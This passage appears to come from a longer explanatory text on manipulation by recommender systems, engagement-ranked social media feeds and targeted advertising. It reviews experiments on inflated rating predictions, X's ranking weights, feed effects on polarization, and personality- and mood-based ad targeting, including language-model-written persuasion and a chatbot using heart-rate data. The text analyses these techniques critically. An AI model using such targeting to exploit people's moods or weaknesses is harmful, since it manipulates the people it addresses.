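Other versions compare films instead of people. *Matrix factorisation* learns a short list of numbers for each person and each film, then predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Commercial systems have moved beyond star ratings. Netflix optimises for signals such as plays and "thumbs", which it uses as stand-ins for whether a member will keep subscribing.

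### When a prediction changes the verdict

A predicted rating is supposed to describe a person's existing taste. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, tested whether it also changes people's opinions. In the first of three laboratory experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and then rated it. The researchers first showed some of them a made-up prediction, presented as a recommender system's, that they would give it 4.5 stars, and showed others a made-up prediction of 1.5 stars.

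People who saw a high prediction gave the episode 3.48 stars on average, and people who saw a low one gave it 2.78. A control group that saw no prediction gave it 3.22. The gap between the high and low groups was about 0.7 of a standard deviation, which researchers usually consider a medium-to-large effect. Showing the prediction after the episode, just before people rated it, had a similar effect, so the effect didn't depend on changing how they experienced the episode. But when the message described the system as an early, tentative version, the gap shrank to 0.25 of a star, too small to distinguish from chance in groups of about 30.

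The second experiment, with 197 people, used a working recommender and moved some of its predictions up or down by 1.5 stars. People shown raised predictions gave ratings about half a star higher than people shown lowered ones, after adjusting for the system's original predictions. People who saw unaltered predictions gave much the same ratings as people who saw none. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each star added to the displayed prediction raised their ratings by about 0.35 stars.

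People might give star ratings carelessly because no money is at stake, so the same researchers asked 169 students how much they would pay for songs. *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that each extra star raised the price students offered by 12–17% when the ratings were random, and by 10–13% when they were real predictions with errors added. In a final experiment, the students had to listen to a sample of every song before naming a price. Random ratings still raised their offers by 8–12% per star, though a short sample leaves some doubt about the whole song.

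*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022) points out that these altered opinions go back into the system as data. Suppose Ana would give a film 3 stars if she saw no prediction, but the system shows her a prediction of 4.5. If the result for jokes carried over to films, she would give it about 3.5. The system would then record an error of 1 star instead of 1.5, so it would look more accurate than it was, and it would learn from an opinion it had partly produced.

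The effect depends on how a service displays its recommendations. The researchers tried seven ways of showing predicted ratings. Graphics weakened the effect, but none of the seven removed it. Lists of top recommendations without ratings had no discernible effect on what people later thought of the items. Most of this research measured opinions within a single session, so it can't show whether the changes last.

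The effect isn't universal either. In *Songs of a Future Past*, Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018) let people buy songs with real money and gave them plenty of time to explore. Star ratings, download counts and recommendations had no influence on what they bought. When the researchers made exploring slightly more cumbersome, sales became more unequal. They concluded that people were taking shortcuts rather than simply following the crowd.

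Recommenders can sway people's ratings even of songs they already like or dislike. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), a "dislike" cue from a recommender lowered people's ratings of songs they liked by 0.78 points, and a "like" cue raised their ratings of songs they disliked by 0.55 points. The "dislike" cues had a stronger effect on people who trusted the system more.

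Trusting a recommender can be reasonable, since its predictions contain information. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, ran an experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial film site. They took the 750 films the site rated most promising for each user and randomly divided them into three groups. The site recommended one group, only asked users about another in surveys, and did neither with the rest. Over six months, more than 1,000 users watched 1.2% of the films in the last group. Being asked about a film raised that figure by 0.2 percentage points, while a recommendation raised it by 1.8. Recommendations also moved users' expectations towards the site's predictions, mainly for films they were unsure about. If the recommendations are honest, this looks more like taking advice than being tricked.

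Even honest advice may be worse than the user's own judgement. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used a survey in which MovieLens members guessed how they would rate films they hadn't seen. In the 551 cases where the member later rated the film, the guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's predictions and 0.54–0.59 for other recommenders that the researchers trained.

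A guess could have influenced the rating that followed it, but guesses about films that members had rated years before and then reported as unseen matched the old ratings almost as well (a correlation of 0.67). The sample covers only films that people chose to rate, and members ignored 98.8% of the survey prompts. The recommenders also did as well as people or better on old films with many ratings. Still, a viewer who changes her opinion to match a predicted rating may often be trusting a prediction less accurate than her own.

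### "Something has to come first"

Defenders of recommenders can borrow an argument from the debate about nudges:

1. Some ordering of the items is unavoidable.
2. What is unavoidable is not manipulation.
3. So ordering the items is not manipulation.

The first premise is true, since even an alphabetical or random list favours some items. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a doctor who tells a patient both the survival rate and the death rate of an operation has to say one of them first.

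It is also plausible that people don't manipulate anyone by doing what they can't avoid. A service has to show items in some order, but it can choose which. Jones, in the subway example, couldn't avoid bumping people, but he could have avoided bumping his rival out of the door. The argument therefore shows only that having some order isn't manipulative in itself, and a particular order still could be.

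A service has to list some film first, but that doesn't justify showing an inflated star rating beside it.

The subway example doesn't show that recommenders do anything wrong, however. Another passenger might use the crush to make room for a parent with a pushchair, and nobody would call that manipulative. Whether a jostle or an ordering is manipulative depends on why someone chose it over the alternatives. A defender of recommenders could therefore make the narrower claim that ranking items by the user's predicted taste isn't manipulation. That claim is much easier to defend, but it no longer relies on ordering being unavoidable, and it doesn't cover a service that ranks on some other basis.

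### Paid placement

Two hypothetical music services have the same songs and make the same predictions about what listeners will enjoy. The taste service plays whichever song a listener is most likely to enjoy. The discount service also gives extra weight to songs whose owners accept lower royalties. Both services predict that one listener has a 60% chance of enjoying song A and a 57% chance of enjoying song B, so the taste service plays A. The owner of B has accepted the lower royalty, so the discount service multiplies B's score by 1.1, which raises it from 57 to 62.7, and plays B.

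The listener loses very little, since she will probably enjoy B and can skip it if she doesn't. But if she takes the choice as a sign of what suits her, as the MovieLens users seem to have done, the discount service has made that sign less reliable without her knowing.

Spotify's Discovery Mode works somewhat like the discount service. Artists' teams select songs for promotion each month. The music distributor LANDR explains in *What is Spotify's Discovery Mode?* that this adds a signal to the algorithms behind personalised listening, which makes a song more likely to come up but doesn't guarantee it. Teams pay nothing in advance, but Spotify takes a 30% commission on the song's recording royalties from streams in "Discovery Mode contexts". Proton, another distributor, says these include Spotify Radio, Autoplay and several kinds of mix. Spotify takes no commission on streams elsewhere.

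Spotify still describes the tool as a beta version. To qualify, an artist team needs at least 25,000 monthly listeners and three eligible songs. Each song must have been on Spotify for 30 days and have had at least 20 streams in Discovery Mode contexts in the previous 28 days. Spotify's *Discovery Mode Self-Serve Terms and Conditions* do not promise streams or places on playlists.

A song that earns 70% of its usual royalty needs about 43% more streams in those contexts to bring in the same money (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). If all its competitors also join, the signal no longer favours any of them over the others, and they all earn less per stream. InsideHook's *Is Spotify's Discovery Mode Screwing Over Artists?* reported that the Future of Music Coalition criticised the tool over its effect on royalties.

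A team's willingness to give up 30% of its royalties may partly reflect confidence that the song will win people over, which a defender could say is useful information for Spotify. But it also depends on how much the team needs exposure and how easily it can afford the discount, and neither has anything to do with a listener's taste.

Disclosing that a recommender favours certain titles might reduce its influence. In *Hidden Intentions Behind Recommender Systems*, Mondragón Briseño (2024) simulated readers using a book recommender. Their preferences shifted by 9.79% when the favouritism was secret, 4.01% when it was disclosed and 2.58% when there was none. The simulated readers reacted to disclosure as the model specified, so we can't infer from these figures how much a label would change real readers' behaviour.

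### How the case scores

A service that ranks films or songs by predicted taste scores low on pressure, because people can ignore a suggestion without penalty. It makes little use of individual weakness, since a record of films that Ana enjoyed mostly reveals her interests. Depth of change is also low, because a suggestion usually affects a single choice, although there is little evidence on lasting changes in taste. Damage to reasoning is low for a plain list but closer to the middle if the service displays an inflated rating. Hiddenness is in the middle, because most users know that their past choices shape the suggestions but couldn't say how.

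Paid placement creates a conflict of interest between a music service and its listeners. A service that chooses songs by taste alone does best when listeners like what they hear, so its interests and theirs mostly coincide. A service that gets a discount for promoting a song keeps more of the money when it plays that song, even if the listener would have preferred another. Labelling the song as a promotion would make the influence less hidden, but the service would still earn more by playing it.

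## Social media feeds ranked for engagement

Film recommenders learn from what people watch, and viewers usually switch off a film they hate. Social media feeds rank other people's posts, many of them about politics, and a user who hates a post may stay to write a furious reply. X, for one, ranks a post higher if the user is likely to reply, even in anger.

### How a feed scores a post

Social media platforms score posts much as the Chinese video platform in the first section scores videos, by adding up weighted predictions of what the user will do:

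score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, such as a like or a reply, or a predicted amount, such as seconds spent looking. Each w is the weight the platform gives that action, which is negative for actions such as reporting a post. The score is an expected utility, as described earlier, with the weights as utilities. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top.

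Twitter, now called X, was the first major platform to publish its ranking formula. Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, thought the weights were the most important thing the company had revealed. In August 2026 X released much more of its code, again with the weights, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's guide to the new code, counts about sixty predictions for every post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20, and each second of viewing 0.004. A report has a weight of −234, since reports are so rare that a smaller penalty would hardly affect the score.

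Suppose X is ranking two posts for a user, Maya. One is a photograph of a comet, and in the other a politician mocks the party she supports. The predictions here are invented, but the weights are X's.

| Action | Weight | Comet: prediction | Comet: points | Jibe: prediction | Jibe: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 12% | 0.060 | 1% | 0.005 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 0.020 | 3% | 0.150 |
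| Copy link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Viewing time | 0.004 | 10 seconds | 0.040 | 15 seconds | 0.060 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| Total | | | 0.158 | | 0.188 |

The jibe ranks first, mainly because Maya is likely to reply to it. If X cut the weight of a reply from 5 to 2, the comet post's score would fall to 0.146 and the jibe's to 0.098, so the comet post would rank first even though the predictions about Maya had not changed. The two posts would tie at a weight of about 3.8.

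X then multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow its author, so a stranger's jibe would drop to 0.141 and rank below a friend's comet post. It also lowers the scores of an author's second and later posts to stop one person from filling the feed.

Companies change the weights often. According to figures quoted by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, the formula that Twitter first published in 2023 weighted a reply 54 times as heavily as a like. The ratio is now 10, or 40 for some posts between people who follow each other. Even if outsiders know the weights, they can't work out why a given user saw a given post. Narayanan points out that Twitter could not release its trained models without exposing users' data, and that a feed's effects also depend on how users and the algorithm respond to each other over time. Researchers therefore have to run experiments to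 learn how a feed affects people.

### Clicks and considered preferences

Defenders of engagement ranking can argue that it gives people what they want, since nobody forces users to like, reply or linger. Twitter's internal tests also found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with a *chronological* one, which shows the latest posts from the accounts they follow.

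*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 806 Twitter users. The researchers collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed (the chronological feed). They shuffled the tweets together and asked, among other things, whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one. On average, users rated the ranked tweets higher, but only by 0.06 standard deviations, a very small difference. Users rated the political tweets in the ranked feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed.

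The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Readers reported slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and calmer, because they thought contented users would come back.

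A later study compared the feeds of 715 X users with their answers to a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values, and that people engaged more with posts they disagreed with. Self-described Democrats got more of these posts, according to 404 Media (2026), though the researchers could not say exactly why.

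Maya might likewise answer the jibe and still say, if asked, that she would rather have seen the comet.

Survey answers are also an imperfect guide to what people want. People may give the answer that sounds respectable, or underrate how much they enjoy arguments. Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each user from the tweets that user said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, largely because it dropped tweets from the other side, but hostile tweets about the reader's opponents remained about as common. Users who only wanted to look fair-minded would probably not have chosen this way, so their answers were probably sincere. Still, a feed built on those answers could be more one-sided than the ranked feed.

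That feed had only about twenty tweets to draw on, half of them already selected for engagement. Users might welcome civil posts from opponents if the pool had more of them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, much of the hostility disappeared and the feed no longer leaned further towards the user's own side.

The claim that engagement ranking gives people what they want is weakest for politics, where users preferred unranked tweets. Across all tweets, the algorithm did slightly better than no ranking, which is modest support given that a company has tuned it for years.

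### Experiments on mood and politics

For a week in January 2012, Facebook ran a notorious experiment on the feeds of 689,003 users, withholding some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock described the results in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (2014). People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative words in their own posts, and the reverse happened in the other group. The differences were at most about one word in a thousand, and counting words is a crude way to measure mood.

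The dispute that followed was mainly about consent. Facebook had not asked users whether they wanted to take part, and the researchers treated acceptance of the company's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University's ethics board did not review the experiment, on the grounds that Facebook had run it. The journal later published an expression of concern that users may have had no proper chance to consent or opt out. Facebook's defenders replied that platforms test changes to their feeds all the time, and that Facebook had at least published the result. But if it is wrong to change people's moods without asking them, unpublished tests that do so are wrong too.

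Later academic experiments have used volunteers. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on the study reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023). The study included more than 20,000 people on each platform and moved some of them from ranked feeds to chronological ones for three months. People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil ones. Their political attitudes and *affective polarization* (hostility towards people who support the other party) did not detectably change. Three related experiments, which cut reshared posts, political advertisements or posts from like-minded sources, also found no effect on polarization.

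*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed how often people saw one kind of post, rather than replacing the whole ranking. For ten days, 1,256 X users used a browser extension, which left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features made up about a tenth of what people saw. The extension pushed these posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another.

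Users rated their feelings about the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). After a week, those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Seeing fewer such posts also made people about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale in surveys inside the feed, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey. About three quarters of users noticed no difference in their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

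A change of two degrees is small. Piccardi and colleagues compare it with about three years of rising hostility between American parties, but it equals that many years partly because hostility rises only slightly each year. The test also ran for only a week, so it could not show whether the change would last.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test. Their extension changed the feeds of American users on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. They compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own in a study of 9,386 people. One ranking promoted compassionate or thoughtful posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics. A third promoted constructive posts without demoting any, a fourth replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to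 both parties, and a fifth showed posts that broke political stereotypes.

Taken together, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people cooled towards their own side. The ranking that demoted outrage and the one that added news had statistically significant effects when tested separately. Stray and colleagues found no effect on empathy, well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, although the researchers found no sign that those who left differed from those who stayed. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people scroll on their phones, so the effect of changing a whole platform might be larger.

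The new rankings cut daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but raised daily use of X by 0.32 minutes, so X's own ranking evidently didn't maximize the time these people spent there. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly under the rankings that added news and challenged stereotypes, so people may not enjoy a feed that makes them less hostile to each other.

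### Switching the ranking on and off

The content of the feeds explains the different results better than the length of the studies does. A week of Piccardi's feed changed people's feelings about the other party, while three months of Guess's did not. Guess's chronological feed on Facebook removed uncivil posts but added untrustworthy ones, and these changes could have offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to a single hostile category by 91% and left most of the feed unchanged.

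The effect may also depend on whether the ranking is switched on or off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, followed 4,965 active American users of X for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, randomly assigning each to the ranked or the chronological feed. About three quarters had used the ranked feed before, so the experiment switched the ranking off for some people and on for others.

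Switching the algorithmic feed off had no significant effect on any political attitude in the study, but switching it on moved people's opinions to the right. Among people who had used the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic one called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift.

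Conservative posts made up 17.1% of X's ranked feed and 14.6% of its chronological one. The ranked feed also contained more posts from political activists and less than half as many from news organisations. People who switched to it began to follow conservative activists. The share of posts by conservative accounts then became 9 percentage points higher even in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. People who turn the ranking off keep the accounts it led them to follow, which may explain why turning it off doesn't undo its effect.

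If that is right, Guess and colleagues' result doesn't show that Meta's algorithms had no influence, because most of their volunteers had used ranked feeds for years and any lasting effect would already have happened. The other possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who accept the default. They were older and more educated, for example, and may have reacted more strongly to unfamiliar posts. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for observable differences, but they acknowledge that a trait such as a desire for control could affect both people's choice of feed and their reaction to it. Group size doesn't explain the result, since about three times as many people took part in the test of switching the algorithm off.

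The studies also measured different things. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarization or party loyalty, which agrees with the Meta study. They did find a change in opinions on current events, where people may have had less settled views. The platform matters too, because X has more political content than most, and the 2023 results reflect one company's ranking under one owner. A feed that promoted both sides equally might change individual opinions without changing the average.

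### Habit, self-control and addiction

The charge that feeds are addictive concerns whether people can stop using them, not which posts they see. Clinicians usually reserve the word "addiction" for loss of control, withdrawal symptoms or continued use despite serious harm. A *habit* is weaker, such as opening an app without thinking while waiting in line. People have a *self-control problem* if they use an app more than they would have chosen in advance, whether or not it seriously harms them.

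Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested for habits and self-control problems in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment on about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid one group to cut down on social media and web browsing for three weeks. The group's use fell by almost an hour a day, and it stayed below the control group's after the payments stopped, as it would if people had weakened a habit. Another group received no payment but could set daily limits on their own apps, which people with perfect self-control would not need. This group used the apps about 22 minutes a day less over twelve weeks. From these results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

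The 31% depends on an economic model of how people plan ahead, and it doesn't mean that 31% of users are addicted. Critics have found faults in the questionnaires that produce high rates of addiction. Liam Satchell and colleagues (2021), in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire*, took questions from these questionnaires and replaced social media with spending time with friends. By the usual scoring rules, 69% of their 807 respondents counted as addicted to spending time with friends.

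Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood argue in *Overestimates of Social Media Addiction Are Common but Costly* (2025) that most heavy use is habit. In their survey of American adults on Instagram, 18% thought they were at least somewhat addicted, but only about 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Encouraging frequent users to think of themselves as addicts also made them feel less in control. But even a low rate would affect many people on a platform with billions of users, and a survey of adults is weak evidence about children.

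None of these studies isolates the ranking from everything else that brings people back, such as notifications and messages from friends. The feed experiments provide some evidence of the ranking's own effect. People spent less time on Facebook and Instagram without the ranking, and those who switched to X's ranked feed were 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut down their use of X. Ranking therefore increases the time people spend. Researchers have not yet shown how much of that added time people would have refused in advance, and lawsuits over addictive design will probably depend on that question.

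### Grades on the six measures

Engagement-ranked feeds fall in the middle for hiddenness. Most people know that a platform is trying to hold their attention, but most volunteers in Piccardi's study didn't notice when their feeds were rearranged. The feeds also fall in the middle for damage to reasoning. Even if all the posts are genuine, a selection weighted towards angry ones gives readers an unrepresentative picture of their opponents.

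A single post puts little pressure on users, since they can scroll past it, but the platform as a whole puts on somewhat more if a person's friends are all there. The feed makes moderate use of individual weakness, because it learns from each person's lapses of self-control as well as their interests.

The conflict of interest is high for political posts that users say they don't want and for time they wish they had spent elsewhere. It is much smaller for a comet photograph that someone is glad to have seen. Depth of change gets the middle grade because the experiments found changes in opinions and in the accounts people follow, but not in party loyalty. None of the experiments lasted long enough to show how years of a ranked feed affect what a person wants.

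## Advertising aimed at personality, mood and weakness

Social media platforms earn most of their money from advertisements shown between posts. A platform gains if a user keeps scrolling, but an advertiser wants a more specific action, such as a click, a purchase or an app installation. Advertising systems therefore predict who will respond to which message, and the advertiser pays for the result.

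### The auction behind each advertisement

Whenever a Facebook or Instagram user is about to see an advertisement, Meta holds a split-second auction among the advertisers trying to reach that user. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Meta at least part-time, describe the auction in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. The winner depends on each advertiser's bid, machine-learning models' predictions of how likely the user is to respond, and the advertisement's quality, which Meta judges partly from earlier users' feedback.

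Leaving quality aside, the value of showing an advertisement is roughly the bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a response. Suppose that three advertisers are competing for one user, with these invented figures:

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Predicted chance of a click | Value of one showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running-shoe shop | $1.00 | 3% | 3.0 cents |
| Puzzle game | $0.50 | 5% | 2.5 cents |
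| Loan company | $4.00 | 0.5% | 2.0 cents |

The shoe shop wins, even though the loan company bids four times as much. But suppose the system learns that this user is twice as likely to click on loan advertisements in the days before payday. On those days, the loan company's advertisement is worth 4 cents and wins. Nobody at the platform or the loan company has to know that the user is short of money.

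### From interests to moods

*What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (Benn and Lazar, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of targeting. *Matching* finds people who may want a product, such as runners for a running shoe. *Tailoring* changes the message to whatever is likely to persuade a particular person. Experiments suggest that tailoring can work, but Benn and Lazar found little public information about how widely companies use it.

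Both kinds can rely on profiling. If a company knows the sexuality of some of its users, it can train a model to infer other users' sexuality from their music, podcasts and browsing. Hiding one of these rarely prevents the inference, because other data usually support it too. The model also depends on thousands of other people's data, which no single user can control. Benn and Lazar therefore doubt that a right over one's own data would solve the problem.

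Machine-learning systems also try to infer personality. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* cites research in which an algorithm given 300 of a person's Facebook "likes" judged their personality more accurately than their spouse did.

Moods can change within minutes, much faster than personality does. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot argued against the opinions of 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. The chatbot received these measurements in half of the conversations. Before participants knew it was receiving them, they rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it did not. Over the whole study, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them.

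The sample was small. Besides giving the chatbot the measurements, the researchers told it to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. They left this instruction out of the other conversations, so it may have made some of the difference by itself. Wei and colleagues did not test whether the chatbot judged anyone's emotions correctly, and it was arguing about everyday opinions, not selling anything.

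### Three campaigns matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known test of personality targeting in real advertising. Facebook let advertisers select people by their likes but not by their personality. The researchers therefore used a database of users who had taken a personality test and shared their likes to find which likes went with particular traits. For example, people who liked "Stargate" and "Computers" tended to be introverted, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

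The first campaign showed women beauty advertisements from a British retailer, written for either extraverts or introverts. The second advertised a crossword app to people high or low in openness, a trait reflecting how much someone prefers novelty to convention. These two campaigns compared people whose advertisement matched their personality with people whose advertisement did not. The third promoted a puzzle game to a mostly introverted audience and compared the company's usual slogan with a calmer one about winding down after a hard day.

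| Product | People reached | Purchases or installs | Gain in clicks from matching | Gain in purchases or installs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 3,129,993 | 390 | None | 54% |
| Crossword app | 84,176 | 500 | 38% | 31% |
| Puzzle game | 534,250 | 1,837 | 30% | 15% |

The gains look much smaller as a share of everyone reached. The beauty campaign led to about 151 purchases per million women when the advertisement matched and 98 when it did not, or one extra purchase for every 19,000 women. Even so, matched advertisements earned the retailer about £4.10 in profit for each pound spent, compared with £3.00 or less for mismatched ones.

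These figures come from guessing each person's personality from a single like, which is a crude method. A platform has far more data and might do better. But even in the crossword campaign, matching ads to personality showed a clear gain only among people low in openness.

### Whether Facebook's delivery system explains the gains

Eckles and colleagues objected to these results. The original researchers had chosen the audience for each advertisement, but Facebook's system chose which members of that audience saw it and may have chosen different kinds of people for different advertisements.

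Suppose two make-up advertisements are equally persuasive to any given woman. With either advertisement, keen shoppers buy 40 times per 100,000 showings, and other women buy 5 times. If keen shoppers make up 20% of the women who see the first advertisement and 10% of those who see the second, the first will get 12 purchases per 100,000 showings and the second 8.5. The first will seem 41% more effective, even though the only difference is who saw each one.

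In *Reply to Eckles et al*, the researchers agreed that delivery systems can distort field studies but thought it unlikely that this explained their results. The pattern of results does make the objection harder to sustain, because Facebook's system would have had to send the extraverts' advertisement to keener shoppers among the extraverts, and the introverts' advertisement to keener shoppers among the introverts. A system that learns separately from each group's responses could do this, but a general preference for one advertisement would not be enough.

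Later work suggests that the problem is common. Braun and Schwartz (2024) found that algorithmic targeting can exaggerate or even reverse the difference between two advertisements. Burtch and colleagues examined 181,890 tests in which Meta's advertisers compared campaigns. They found that 22% of the differences between audiences in age, sex and other characteristics were large enough to matter by a common standard. The figure was 0.16% in 3,204 tests that randomly prevented some people from seeing a campaign.

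The 2017 campaigns therefore show that matched advertisements sold more, but not how much of the gain came from the match.

### Messages written for one person

Until recently, someone had to write every version of a tailored advertisement. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, used OpenAI's language models to write them, with prompts as simple as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". They showed the results to 1,788 people in seven experiments. No platform decided who saw what, so the objection about Facebook's delivery system does not apply.

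Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 favoured the matched message, and 20 of these were statistically significant. Matching worked fairly reliably for extraversion and openness but not for agreeableness. In the last experiment, the researchers already knew each person's personality and had a model write advertisements for that person alone. People who first saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would spend $117 more on the trip than people who first saw a generic one. The same method produced no significant gain for Nike sneakers.

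These were survey answers, and nobody had to buy anything. In a stricter experiment, where each person saw only one version of an advertisement, people rated matched messages as more effective but were not willing to pay significantly more.

Newer tests suggest that good writing may matter more than personalisation. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, found that people liked AI advertisements written for their personality about as much as similar ones by human experts (51.1% to 48.9%). When both the AI and the experts used general techniques such as appeals to authority or popularity, people chose the AI's version 59.1% of the time.

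In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured donations of real money. In two experiments with about 650 people each, participants read an appeal from each of six cancer charities, then divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. Appeals written by a language model raised slightly more than those written by people. Tailoring an appeal to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity helped in the second experiment but not in the first, where appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse.

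Telling people that an advertisement is tailored seems to offer little protection. In one of their 2024 experiments, Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities, and this did not detectably change the matching effect. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports a similar result for political advertisements.

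### What is known about Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had not agreed to share it. It worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign and advertised its ability to target voters by personality. When the story broke in 2018, many people assumed the firm had helped decide the election.

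The data collection is well established, but the effect on voters is not. No published experiment compared people who saw the firm's messages with similar people who didn't. Matz and colleagues mention news reports that one of the 2016 campaigns used psychological profiles to keep some Americans from voting, but say it is uncertain whether the reports are true. Michal Kosinski, who worked on the 2017 study but never for the firm, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that psychological targeting is an effective tool of mass persuasion. The evidence for that claim about the technique comes from selling lipstick and games, and changing someone's vote is probably harder.

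### Runners, teenagers and a desperate traveller

Consider three uses of the same technology.

A company shows an advertisement for running shoes to a man who reads about marathons. He may be glad to see it, and he can easily ignore it. But someone who exercises compulsively might have the same browsing history and find the advertisement harder to ignore.

In May 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked document that Facebook staff had prepared for an advertiser. The document described how the company could tell from young people's activity when they felt stressed, insecure or worthless. Facebook replied that it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state. It said the research was meant to show marketers how people express themselves, used anonymous, aggregated data, and had not been used to target advertisements.

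Even if that reply is accurate and the worst reading of the document is wrong, an advertising auction can reach insecure teenagers without a tool for targeting them. If they click on cosmetics advertisements more often after a bad evening, a system that predicts clicks may learn to show them more of those advertisements at such times, even if the company can truthfully say it has no category called "insecure".

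A woman's father is dying, and she needs to fly home tonight. An airline infers from her searches that she is desperate and charges her $700 for a seat it sells to others for $300. If the seat costs the airline $200, and 90% of ordinary travellers would pay $300 but only 5% would pay $700, the airline expects to make $90 per ordinary traveller at the lower price and $25 at the higher one. If 80% of desperate travellers would pay $700, it expects to make $400 per desperate traveller at that price, and the other 20% don't get home.

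The six measures help show what changes. The grades for the teenager apply only if an advertiser did use her mood to sell cosmetics to her.

| Measure | Runner | Teenager | Traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiddenness | Low | High | High |
| Damage to reasoning | Low | High | Low |
| Pressure | Low | Low | Middle |
| Use of individual weakness | Low | High | High |
| Conflict of interest | Low | High | High |
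| Depth of change | Low | Middle | Low |

The teenager's case is worse than the runner's on every measure except pressure. The advertisement works because she feels bad about herself, and it may strengthen that feeling. If she felt better the next morning, she might not want the product.

The traveller is different because nothing distorts her reasoning. Getting home is worth $700 to her. The airline didn't cause her emergency, but it uses it to charge her more. If this wrongs her, it is better described as exploitation, which Benn and Lazar treat as a separate objection from manipulation. The airline could point out that personal prices also help people, such as students who get discounts. But a student discount is based on how little someone can afford, whereas her price is based on how badly she needs the flight, and she may be poor too.

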